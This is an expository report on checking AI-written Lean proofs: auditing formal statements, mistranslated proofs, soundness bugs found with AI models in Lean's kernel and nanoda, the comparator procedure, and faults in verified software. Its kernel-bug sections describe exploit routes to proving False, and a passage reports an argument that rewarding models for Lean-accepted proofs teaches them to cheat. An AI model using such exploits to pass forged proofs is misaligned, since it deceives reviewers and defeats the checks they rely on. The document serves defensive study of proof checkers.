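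Sometimes there is no code to audit. In January 2026, a newcomer to the Lean forum asked about a claimed Lean proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, are well behaved. Another member replied that the promised Lean file was missing (*Budden's claims about Navier Stokes*, Zulip Chat Archive, 2026).

### Long proofs, long statements and a statement that was too weak

The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is short enough for anyone to audit once they know about the zero, but running the check on the proof is harder. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of proof. He writes on Xena that he put them in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files. His computer then ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile, and the company gave him temporary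 access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, where it compiled. Anyone can in principle repeat such a check, but Buzzard needed a machine from the company whose claim he was checking.

To check the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a reader would have to go through about 5,600 lines of definitions. The company Axiom announced the formal proof, and the statement is in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated Lean library, in a file that imports over 250,000 lines of code. Many of the definitions describe the sporadic groups, exceptional cases that fit no general pattern, and Mathlib does not yet include most of these groups. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry that nobody has proved in Lean, also relies on over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib.

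Buzzard thinks the proof by Axiom's system is by far the strongest evidence that the formal statement of the classification is correct. If one of the definitions described the wrong group, the list would probably be missing a group that belongs on it. The theorem would then be false, and the kernel would have rejected any proof. This is a good argument that the list isn't missing any groups, but a weaker one that it has no extra groups. If the theorem is only that every finite simple group is on the list, it would still be true if a loose definition let in extra groups.

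OpenAI proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical theory. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them.

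### When the formal proof takes another route

Bastounis and colleagues distinguish two tasks that are both called "autoformalisation". In the easier task, someone has already stated a theorem correctly in Lean, and an AI system uses a written proof as a guide to produce a Lean proof. The system revises its attempt until Lean accepts it, so its final argument may differ from the written one. In the harder task, the system translates a whole paper or book and has to preserve the meaning of every definition, statement and argument.

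Bastounis and colleagues show that translating a wrong proof into Lean can hide its error. Their example is a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. It factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, although the original expression equals 1 there. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked ChatGPT to write the wrong argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation and returned a valid proof. Someone who saw only that the Lean code compiled might conclude that the original argument was sound.

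They found similar differences between the written paper and the Lean proof in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations. OpenAI proved that a solution can blow up, or break down after a finite time. To control m derivatives of the output of an operation on functions, one lemma in the paper requires bounds on m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean result requires m + 5.

The extra derivative comes from an infinite sum over the points k of a two-dimensional grid. The written proof bounds the terms by a multiple of 1/|k|³. This is enough for the sum to converge, because the number of grid points at a distance of about r from the centre grows in proportion to r, so together they contribute about r × 1/r³ = 1/r². The Lean proof uses a multiple of 1/|k|⁴ instead, which requires one more derivative. The resulting bound is weaker but still usable, because the functions in question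 have derivatives of every order.

The written and Lean versions differ more in their bounds on the effect of pressure, which concern the difference between two velocity fields. The written bound depends only on the size of that difference, while the Lean bound also depends on how steeply the difference varies from place to place. The two proofs use different arguments, and the written bound does not follow from the Lean one.

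Bastounis and colleagues call these differences mistranslations, but they do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows "that the theorem is correct". The blow-up theorem is therefore unaffected. The differences matter to a mathematician who wants to reuse a step. Anyone who cites the four-derivative bound relies on the written proof, because Lean has checked only the five-derivative version. The problem is more serious with paper 194, because Lean has not checked the announced theorem itself.

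The mathematician Emily Riehl remarks in the Zulip Chat Archive's *Discussion* (2025) that a theorem is often true even when its written proof contains a mistake.

### What a worst-case theorem implies

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about how hard faithful translation can be. They imagine a textbook whose author picks a polynomial p from a numbered list and defines N as the smallest n for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

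The remark is simple algebra if r exists, but r does not exist for some polynomials. If p is x₁ + x₂ − n, the equation has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0 for every n, so N and r do not exist. Lean can still accept a translation of the remark. Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so N becomes 0, r becomes 1, and the algebra holds for r = 1.

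A faithful translator would have to refuse such cases, so it would need to determine whether N exists. The theorem is that when the equation has nine or more unknowns, no program can do this for every polynomial on the list, even if it could consult an imaginary device that solved the halting problem (determining whether any given program will ever stop). Bastounis and colleagues make the problem harder still, with no upper limit, by adding further layers of "for all" and "there exists" to the definition of N.

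This worst-case result rules out a translator that always gives an answer and is never wrong, but it does not show how often a translator will fail on the theorems that mathematicians actually write. Similarly, no program can solve the halting problem in general, yet engineers regularly prove that particular programs stop.

The theorem also does not rule out a translator that sometimes answers "I don't know" or asks the author. The translator could instead write "if N exists" into the formal statement and leave someone else to prove that it does. Bastounis and colleagues might object that this changes the author's claim, but a reader can at least see the change. A human translator would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the arithmetic, not the language.

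In practice, the example is more useful than the theorem because it suggests that auditors should look closely at any definition that returns a default value.

### How often statements go wrong

Only audits of real translations can show how often they fail. Bastounis and colleagues recount a case from spring 2026, when Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness mainly with other AI systems. Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean forum, looked at a book for which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements, and could not find a formalised statement without a fatal error. Another member, Brian Nugent, found that in algebraic geometry the system had apparently proved only what Mathlib already contained. Each examined only part of the collection, so their comments do not give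 an overall error rate.

Several projects have produced figures on the accuracy of formal statements. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) re-examined miniF2F, a set of competition problems stated in Lean. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) compared the reported accuracy of a leading translation model with a Lean expert's judgement. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind collection, mainly of open problems, whose maintainers revise faulty statements. The most careful audit is *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), by Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, including Buzzard. Over ten months, they wrote formal statements by hand for the main results of 50 papers in that leading journal, reviewed them in depth, and then asked AI models to look for mistakes.

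| Source | What people checked | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* | Formal statements of competition problems | Errors in about 40% |
| *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* | Output of one translation model | 33% wrong, against a reported 3% |
| Browning and colleagues | The 3,604 statements in the Google DeepMind collection | 511 corrections so far, or about 14 per 100 statements |
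| Browning and colleagues | 50 statements that people had written and reviewed | Mistakes in 11, or 22% |
| Xena | 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code | Main theorem missing from the code for about 38, or 13% |

These figures measure different things, so averaging them would make no sense. The translation model dates from 2025, and current models are much better. A missing main theorem is also a different fault from a wrong definition. But the gap between 3% and 33% is a reason to ask who did the judging before believing any reported accuracy.

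The 22% is the most worrying figure, because experienced people had written and reviewed those statements. Most were also relatively easy to state, since Mathlib already had every definition needed for 36 of the 50. With only 50 statements, the figure is imprecise, and its standard 95% interval is about 13% to 35%. In the invented hospital calculation, the risk of a wrong statement was 2%, which looks too low for a statement that nobody has audited, although the audit figures come from mathematics and may not apply to software specifications.

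The Annals audit also shows that mistakes can be corrected. The team fixed all the problems before publishing the statements, and by October nobody had found another. By then other groups had submitted accepted formal proofs for 40 of the 50 statements, so those 40 are at least not false.

For *StepFun-Formalizer* (2025), two Lean experts examined 100 statements written by AI models and sorted the common errors. Some models misunderstood the problem. Others left out an object, such as the constant in an indefinite integral, or a condition, such as when the two sides of an inequality are equal. A model might also translate only one direction of an "if and only if". Lean's compiler reports type errors, such as using a number where a set belongs, but it doesn't report any of these other errors.

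*The Signal-Coverage Matrix* (2026) counts type errors separately from errors of meaning. In 23 cases, a model corrected a statement whose only fault was a type error. The paper also traces some of the most persistent disagreements over meaning to bugs in the reference answers, so a model may lose marks for a correct translation.

The original text can also be at fault. *Formal Conjectures* distinguishes mistakes in translating a clear statement from mistakes caused by a source that lacks detail or does not say what its author intended. In 7 of the 50 Annals papers, the AI audit found a missing assumption without which the published theorem was false. One theorem gives an upper bound that includes the logarithm of a whole number ℓ. When ℓ = 1, the logarithm is 0 and so is the bound, but the quantity being bounded is positive. The theorem needed the condition that ℓ is at least 2. Most slips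 like this are trivial, and an expert reader would supply the condition without noticing, but a formal statement has to include it.

### Ways to check a statement

An auditor first needs to know which lines to read. Lean users can write the theorem they want proved in a short file, and a separate program then checks that the AI-written proof establishes exactly that statement and uses only permitted axioms. This prevents an AI system from proving a slightly different theorem unnoticed, but people still have to read the short file and every definition it uses.

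Auditors have less to read if the definitions come from a library that many people have already reviewed and used. In a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, Joseph Myers argues that people who build Mathlib also develop a shared understanding of why each definition takes the form it does. An AI system might write 1,000 proofs using an awkward definition without changing it, whereas people who struggled with it would probably fix it.

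The main limit of reviewed libraries is coverage. Browning and colleagues rated 207 recent Annals papers and found that they could state the main results of only 40 directly with Mathlib's existing definitions. For 30 others, writing the missing definitions would be a major research project. In symplectic geometry and several other fields, they often could not even state the theorems. AI-generated libraries such as Tau Ceti could fill these gaps sooner, but the team warns that every definition would still need careful review.

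Another approach is to test a definition on cases with known answers. The smallest sporadic group has 7,920 elements, so a formal definition of it that gives any other number is wrong, though one that gives 7,920 may still describe a different group of the same size. A poorly chosen case can also miss an error. Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem passes at a = b = c = 1, because 1 + 1 ≠ 1, and fails only when someone tries 0. Empty sets, zeros and other extreme cases are good first tests because authors tend to forget them.

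Proving the consequences that a definition should have is more demanding, and it can reveal a statement that is too weak. The Yang–Mills committee used its stronger tests for this. A simple proof or disproof of a theorem that should be hard also suggests a mistake in the statement, so Browning and colleagues asked for any such proofs in their instructions for the AI audit. *Formal Conjectures* describes regular AI runs that either solve a problem or prompt people to revise its statement. These methods can show that a statement is wrong, but one that passes may still have a fault that nobody thought to test for.

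Translating the Lean code back into prose lets people who cannot read Lean help audit it. Suppose an AI system was asked to formalise "there are infinitely many odd numbers" and wrote "prime" for "odd". Lean would accept a proof, since both statements are true, but anyone who read an accurate back-translation would notice the change. Back-translation would help less with the textbook example, because a natural description of the Lean definition, "the smallest n with no solution", leaves out the default value of 0. Bastounis and colleagues object that someone must also check that the back-translation is faithful, so it cannot guarantee anything. It is still a way to find mistakes that takes little effort, and it works especially well if the system that translates the code is not the one that wrote it.

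A paper's author is well placed to judge whether the formal statement is the intended one. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) explains how he uses AI and Lean in his own research and gives instructions for any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model. But authors also overlook things, as the seven Annals papers with missing assumptions show. A few times, Browning's team noticed a problem in a paper and asked its authors what they had meant, which works only while the authors can still answer.

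Anyone who publishes a formal proof can list where it differs from the paper. Browning and colleagues published the missing assumptions they had found and explained why each was necessary. A similar list for OpenAI's release would have shown readers that the Lean code for paper 194 proves less than Lech's conjecture. Terence Tao suggests in the Zulip Chat Archive that mathematicians could formalise only the most intricate part of an argument and take the supporting lemmas as axioms. Those lemmas would appear in Lean's list of axioms, but a weakened bound or a misread definition would not, so someone has to notice these before they can be listed. Bastounis and colleagues found their two Navier–Stokes examples with the help of an AI model, which took about three minutes on each once they had told it where to look. They describe the manual checking as delicate and very time-consuming, and they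 expect there are more such examples.

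## Attacks on proof checkers: can the checker be wrong?

Auditing a statement is worthwhile only if the checker rejects proofs of false statements. Buzzard relied on the checker doing so when he took the formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups as evidence that its definitions were right. A soundness bug, which lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement, would weaken that argument.

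A single soundness bug can let someone prove anything. In Lean, False is a statement that should have no proof, and every other statement follows from it. Someone who gets the kernel to accept a proof of False can add one line to get a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, or of the claim that an encryption library never leaks a key. People who test checkers therefore usually try to prove False, or something equivalent such as 0 = 1.

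Such bugs existed before AI models began to search for them in 2026. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, notes that people have found them in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, and he does not rule out that someone could find a very serious new one at any time.

In March, a researcher named Stérin used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to look for soundness bugs in several checkers. The search produced seven proofs of a falsehood in Rocq, none in Lean's official kernel, and two in nanoda, a separate checker for Lean proofs that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

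Lean's clean result lasted until July, when the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* announced the repair of a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could exploit it only through a metaprogram (code that Lean runs while it builds a proof) running in the same process as the kernel. Such a metaprogram already has more direct ways to make Lean accept a bad proof, so the bug added little to what an attacker could do. The next bug, three days later, was more serious.

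### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with AI assistance. It had no gaps, and Lean's list of the axioms it used showed nothing unusual. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of the checker nanoda.

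Kumar is a co-author of Candle, a formally verified proof checker. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post announcing a bet between two formal-methods specialists, he cheekily used the disproof to help launch a company that relies on Candle.

On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of False and reported it. De Moura and his colleagues pushed a fix an hour later, and a repaired version of Lean is dated the same day.

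The fault was a missing check on definitions. Lean users can define a type of object in terms of itself, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. The kernel rewrites such a definition in a simpler form. If the simpler form did not use some part of the original, the kernel dropped that part without checking that it made sense. The software that translates users' input would normally catch the mistake, but a metaprogram can send a definition straight to the kernel.

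Nanoda did check the part that Lean's kernel dropped, but its older version had an unrelated fault and did not always confirm that an object had the type an expression claimed. The false proof placed an expression that exploited this fault in the part that Lean's kernel dropped. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda fault, and its maintainers had fixed it, about a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggests instead that models strong enough to find both bugs had just become available.

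A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug because its developers had copied the official kernel's treatment of these definitions. They are proving lean4lean correct, but their proof did not yet cover that part of the code. De Moura says they would have found the bug when they tried to finish the proof.

On 2 August, Brossard (2026) published a public security advisory, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, in which he reproduced the attack with a proof that 0 = 1. He warned that forged proofs could mislead certification schemes that accept formal proofs. He also wrote that no stable release contained the fix, but this appears to be a mistake, because The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* describes a stable release with the fix from five days earlier.

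The bug is listed in the public catalogue of security flaws as CVE-2026-72844. According to Lutra Security's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026), the security firm VulnCheck reserved the number on 10 August and published the entry on 20 August. Brossard had rated the bug 7.1 out of 10, or "high". Intruder's *CVE-2026-72844* (2026) lists the same component ratings but gives a total of 6.3, or "medium", which is what the standard formula yields. The scoring system was designed for attacks on computers, and neither score measures how much harm a false theorem could do.

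Brossard lists every version of Lean 4 up to 4.31.0 as affected. If he is right, the bug was already in the kernel when Stérin's search found nothing in March. A search can find nothing because the kernel is sound, but also because the model was too weak or too little effort went into the search.

### Three more routes to False

In August, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to find three more ways to prove False in Lean, according to *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* in The Lean Language Reference.

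One came from the way the kernel reused earlier comparisons. If it had found that a equals b and that b equals c, it treated a and c as equal. That inference is valid, but the kernel's equality test sometimes fails to recognise equal expressions. A direct comparison of a and c could therefore fail, yet succeed if each had first been compared with b. An OpenAI agent used this inconsistency to construct two different proofs of False, both of which Nanoda rejected.

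Another came from a test that separates statements from data. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as interchangeable, but treating data this way would make 0 and 1 equal. When the kernel could not determine whether it had a statement or data, it returned "not a statement" instead of rejecting the input. Nanoda also accepted the resulting false proof. The developers believe lean4lean does not have the bug.

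The last flaw was in Lean's runtime, the code that manages memory while Lean runs. The runtime counts how many places use each object, and an attacker could force the counter past its limit and corrupt the memory the kernel was working with. The attack requires a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. Checkers that do not use Lean's runtime, including nanoda, were not affected.

The developers also stopped supporting old versions of GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic on very large numbers, because bugs in those versions could make Lean accept incorrect results in rare cases. Some official Lean releases had been using one of these versions. Even a kernel short enough to read in an afternoon may depend on a large library that its readers never inspect.

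### A contradiction from compiled code

The security company Trail of Bits found a different kind of fault while using GPT-5.6 to test a code review method. Its post, *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, shows a very short Lean proof of the theorem, with the blue marks that Lean's editor displays beside a finished proof.

The fault was in a library function that extracts part of a string of text. Lean has two versions of this function, a logical definition that the kernel uses and a faster compiled version. When the starting position was extremely large, the definition gave an empty string and the compiled version returned the whole string. A proof could therefore use the definition to show that the result was empty and the compiled code to show that it was not. Any statement follows from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

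Trail of Bits stresses that this is not a kernel bug. The kernel accepted a compiled program's answer as an assumption, without checking it, and the rest of the proof followed validly. Lean records the assumption as an extra axiom, so anyone who lists the axioms of the "proof" sees Lean's three standard ones and a fourth with "native" in its name. In the Collatz case, listing the axioms didn't reveal the problem, because the kernel treated every step as checked.

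Since version 4.29.0, Lean has added a separate axiom for each calculation that a proof takes from compiled code, according to The Lean Language Reference. Previously, one general axiom covered them all. Readers could already see that a proof relied on the compiler, and the separate axioms let them see where.

A Lean developer proposed a fix for the compiled function about 90 minutes after the report, and the team adopted it within about three hours. Making the definition and the compiled version agree took five days. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1.

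### Why a second checker helps less against a search

If two checkers each miss one error in 1,000 and their faults are unrelated, together they miss one in 1,000,000. This holds only for accidental errors, such as an honest author's mistake that happens to trigger a fault in a checker. An AI system searching for faults can learn from each attempt and work on the checkers one at a time.

Suppose that, for each of two checkers, one attempt in 1,000 reveals a fault. A system that submitted proofs blindly until one fooled both checkers at once would need 1,000,000 attempts on average. A system that searched for a fault in each checker separately would need about 2,000 attempts in all, plus the work of putting both faults into one proof.

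| Number of checkers | Average attempts if the proof must fool all of them by chance | Average attempts if the search takes them one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 1,000,000,000 | 3,000 |

Each extra checker multiplies the protection against accidents by 1,000. Against a search, it adds only another 1,000 attempts.

The figures do not include the work of combining the faults, which may provide most of the remaining protection. A trick that gets past nanoda normally has to get past Lean's kernel too. In July it did not have to, because Lean's kernel ignored the part of the proof that contained the trick. Other pairs of faults may be impossible to combine. The August bug that confused statements with data required no combining, because a single false proof got past both checkers.

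The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test of Lean checkers, gives some idea of how often different checkers make the same mistake. In late November it listed 36 checkers and 97 invalid proofs that they should reject. Nine of the checkers accepted at least one invalid proof, making 29 wrong acceptances in total, and six of the nine accepted the same one. If the errors had been spread at random, the chance that any of the 97 proofs would be accepted by six checkers would be less than 1 in 10,000.

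The six checkers are written in five programming languages, but two pairs have related names and probably share code. The tests are also chosen to be difficult, and programmers tend to make the same mistakes on difficult cases. Both are reasons not to multiply the checkers' error rates together. Writing a kernel in a new language removes faults caused by the old language's compiler, but not a misunderstanding of Lean's rules.

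Paulson doubts that independent checkers are worth the overhead. Lean stores a complete proof term so that other programs can recheck it. He compares this to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, and then finding that the spare does not work either. At the end of July he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

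Two days later de Moura reported that a cybersecurity model from OpenAI had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. Nanoda's rejection of the two August exploits is further evidence against Paulson's doubt. But these were planned attacks by people who reported what they found, so they do not show how often a second checker catches a false proof that someone is trying to pass off as real.

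Paulson's other criticism is harder to answer. He blames the July bug on how much Lean's kernel does. In the older design used by Isabelle and HOL Light, the kernel contains a few basic rules, and the system derives more complicated constructions from them. Under that design, a mistake in handling self-referring definitions would usually make a proof fail, because the kernel would still check every step against the basic rules. Lean's kernel handles such definitions itself, and the July bug was in that part of the kernel.

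### The defence of the kernels

On Xena, Buzzard rejects two extreme conclusions that people might draw: that any paper with Lean code is definitely correct, and that soundness bugs and cheating AI systems have made the check almost worthless. The record of the bugs supports him.

The known bugs do not seem to have led anyone to believe a false theorem for long, or to have overturned a genuine one. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* explains that the three August bugs that allowed a proof of False all need deliberately constructed input and do not threaten people who check only their own ordinary code. Neither these release notes nor de Moura's account of the July bug names a real theorem whose proof depended on one of these bugs.

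*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) provides more direct evidence for Mathlib. It introduces con-leche, a new kernel with a formal proof of its own consistency. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts holds in a mathematical model built from set theory, so if set theory is consistent, con-leche can never accept a proof of False. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads. Mathlib's theorems therefore do not depend on the mistakes that people found in the official kernel.

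The official kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof, which brings back the regress that Pollack described. The proof doesn't depend on that kernel alone, though, because nanoda and lean4lean also accept the con-leche files that the Kernel Arena uses as a test. Con-leche still relies on Lean's compiler and runtime, where the August memory fault was. Breitner therefore had an AI system translate it into Rust and proved that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. Rust's compiler is unlikely to have exactly the same fault as Lean's, so faults in this pair are more likely to be independent than faults in two kernels whose authors read the same code. Both kernels would still be affected by an error in the consistency proof, which they share.

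Quick repairs are also part of the defence, but they start only when someone notices a problem. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, the Collatz disproof invited suspicion because it claimed to settle a famous problem and used unusual commands, and anyone who reviewed it, including Claude, could find the cheat. Written as ordinary Lean source, the defective definition would have produced an error message before reaching the kernel.

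Max and Thomas, who wrote the post, have bet $256 on whether the next flaw will be as easy to find. Max expects that within a year someone will publish a flawed AI-generated proof of a significant result that passes the recommended checks, and that experienced Lean programmers will examine it for at least 48 hours before anyone finds the flaw. He argues that AI companies reward models for proofs that Lean accepts, and that this training teaches models to cheat. Thomas, who writes and reviews metaprograms for the Mathlib Initiative, also expects more soundness bugs. But he thinks an exploit needs unusual code, and that Lean gives investigators many ways to inspect a suspicious proof without running any of the attacker's programs.

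Thomas has the better evidence so far, though it comes from proofs that people were eager to examine. He admits he worries about a small exploit inside a very large proof, since a model can produce 100 million lines of code. A false lemma would be even harder to notice if it supported a theorem that everyone already believes, because the theorem would surprise nobody.

### The recommended way to check an untrusted proof

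The Lean Language Reference recommends different checks for different levels of distrust. For an honest author's work, the blue marks in the editor and a list of the axioms the proof uses are usually enough. The tool lean4checker then reruns the stored proofs through the kernel, which catches theorems that metaprograms added without a check. For proofs that may be malicious, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed, the reference recommends the program comparator.

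Comparator's developers first built it for a series of competitions in which AI models write Lean proofs. Lean's *Comparator* and the current reference describe the procedure:

1. A person writes a "challenge" file with the theorem's statement and no proof. This has to happen before anyone compiles the untrusted proof on that machine, because code in the proof could alter the challenge.
2. Comparator builds the untrusted proof in a sandbox, so that any metaprograms run where they can do little damage.
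3. It exports the result to a file of plain data, which contains nothing that can run.
4. Outside the sandbox, it compares the theorem with the one in the challenge file, along with every definition that the statement uses.
5. It confirms that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
6. It gives the exported proof to one or more kernels. In "paranoid" mode these include the official kernel, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron.

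The separate process is there because a metaprogram that shares the kernel's memory can tamper with the kernel. The comparison with the challenge file also detects when an attacker changes the meaning of a symbol.

| Fault | What would have exposed it |
|---|---|
| Hulin's bug, July | Checking the exported proof in a separate process |
| False Collatz disproof, July | An up-to-date nanoda |
| Remembered comparisons, August | Nanoda |
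| Confusion of statements with data, August | Probably lean4lean |
| Corrupted memory, August | A checker that does not use Lean's runtime, such as nanoda |
| Trail of Bits' short proof of Fermat | The list of permitted axioms |

In July, Comparator would have accepted some of these proofs. It always ran the official kernel, but nanoda was optional and no other kernel was available. It would have accepted the Collatz disproof if it ran without nanoda or with a version of nanoda more than about a week old. The August proof that fooled both kernels would probably have passed even with everything up to date. Adding more kernels has closed these gaps. In the Kernel Arena, none of the five kernels that now come with Lean accepts any of the 97 invalid proofs, although con-leche and con-ron give no verdict on three of them. Many of these tests are based on bugs that the developers already know about,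 so a perfect score is only weak evidence that a kernel has no undiscovered bugs.

Checking proofs with more kernels also produces more false alarms. Lean4lean wrongly rejects 7 of the Arena's 150 valid proofs, including a very large one about the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations. A wrong rejection cannot make anyone believe a false theorem, but it wastes time, and people who get used to overruling a checker may overrule it when it is right.

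Even the full procedure assumes that Lean's logic is consistent, that comparator works correctly, that the sandbox is secure, and that no single fault affects every kernel. The person who writes the challenge must also state the right theorem. Some challenges ask the solver to fill in a blank, such as "the Riemann hypothesis holds if and only if ___", where the author wants "true" or "false". A solver can instead write "the Riemann hypothesis", which makes the statement trivial to prove. Comparator accepts this, so its documentation requires a further check of every such answer, possibly by a person.

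In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) tested that last assumption with a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, which is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The misleading version requires only that the sum of two primes minus the even number be zero, and for natural numbers Lean gives 0 whenever the true difference would be negative. The primes 3 and 3 satisfy this condition for 20, because 6 − 20 counts as 0. They also satisfy it for every other even number from 6 upwards, so the proof is trivial. Of the 999,998 even numbers that Karazoupis tested, 3 + 3 is the right answer only for 6. All six of comparator's kernel checks accepted the proof, correctly, because the theorem as written is true.

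## Bug hunts in verified software: where do faults remain?

Verified software can fail even if the checker is sound and the theorem states what was intended, because every running program depends on things its proof doesn't cover. Three groups have searched for faults in software that its developers had proved correct. They found some serious faults, but none of the faults they traced contradicted a proved theorem.

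### How the testers searched

A compiler translates a program into machine code, and a faulty compiler can turn a correct program into a wrong one. CompCert is a C compiler with a formal proof that its translation preserves a program's meaning. In a 2011 study, researchers tested it and ten other C compilers with Csmith, which generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and investigated any compiler whose version gave a different answer. This method works only if compilers rarely make the same mistake. The researchers never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer, whereas six of the Lean checkers in the Kernel Arena accepted the same invalid proof.

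*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examines three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In each, several servers store copies of the same data and follow a protocol, a set of rules for keeping the copies consistent when messages arrive late or a server crashes. The team read the code, duplicated and reordered messages, simulated disk errors, and checked whether a fault in one system also occurred in the others. They found no faults in the protocols in more than eight months of searching.

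*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes Kiran Gopinathan's April 2026 test of lean-zip, the Lean version of zlib whose main theorem is that decompression restores the original data. Gopinathan deleted the theorems and documentation so that Claude, the AI testing agent, would not learn about the proofs and give up early. Claude then ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software many altered inputs and watch for crashes, for about 19 hours and a total of 105,823,818 runs.

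| Where the fault was | CompCert | IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | lean-zip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unproved code or a library it used | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| Language runtime | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Specification or formal model | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Verification tools | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The table leaves out a handful of CompCert crashes that the testers did not trace to a particular part.

### Unproved code beside proved code

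One Csmith program tested whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that could only be 0 or 1. This is always true, but the version compiled by CompCert evaluated it as false because it treated −1 as the unsigned number 4,294,967,295. This fault and five like it were in the front end, the part of the compiler that prepares a program for the verified stages. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to cover more of the front end.

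In the distributed systems, 11 of the 16 faults were in what Fonseca and colleagues call the shim layer, which connects the proved code to the network and the disk. Nine of the 11 could make servers crash or hang. Chapar's algorithms assume a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates through UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. If an old update arrived again, the server reapplied it and could overwrite a newer value. Verdi's servers regularly saved a snapshot of their data but erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash at that moment lost data.

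Lean-zip's denial-of-service fault was in its archive parser, which reads the headers of ZIP files. An attacker can make a 156-byte file whose header gives the size of its compressed data as several exabytes (billions of gigabytes). The parser requested that much memory without checking the number against the size of the file, and the program crashed. The ordinary unzip program makes this check.

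The parser has no theorems. kirancodes.me reports this when explaining the fault, but when describing the set-up it counts ZIP handling as part of the "verified code". If a specialist can lose track of which code the proof covers, a customer who reads "verified" in a product description is probably more likely to make the same mistake.

The Ethereum Foundation found similarly loose wording in an announcement about a virtual machine from the company Succinct. The announcement used the word "correctness", but the proofs established only soundness, a narrower property, and only for certain instructions. The proofs also assumed that the "bus infrastructure" worked correctly.

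### Faults in the runtime

The other fault Gopinathan found was in Lean's runtime, which every Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes, 24 of them for its own records. A 64-bit computer can count only up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 before it returns to zero. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum is 2⁶⁴ + 23, which the computer records as 23. The runtime therefore reserves only about 23 bytes but lets the program read an almost unlimited amount of data into them. The excess overwrites neighbouring memory, which attackers can sometimes exploit to take control of a program.

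A ZIP file with its declared size set to the maximum could trigger the overflow. A size check in lean-zip's parser would have blocked both this attack and the denial of service, but other Lean programs would still have used the faulty runtime. When Gopinathan published the results, every version of Lean had the fault and a fix was pending.

Commenters on Hacker News objected that the post's title implied a flaw in the proof. One argued that the overflow would disappear once the developers repaired the runtime, and the proof would still hold. The reply was that users run the whole program, and someone whose bitcoins are stolen will not care that the fault was in the runtime.

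The objection is correct about the theorem, though users do need what the reply says they need. But the absence of memory faults in lean-zip's own code may make the experiment look like stronger evidence for proof than it is. The main theorem is about recovering the original data, and Claude, which didn't know about the proofs, attributed the memory safety to the Lean language. Gopinathan did not test an unverified compression library in Lean, which might have done as well.

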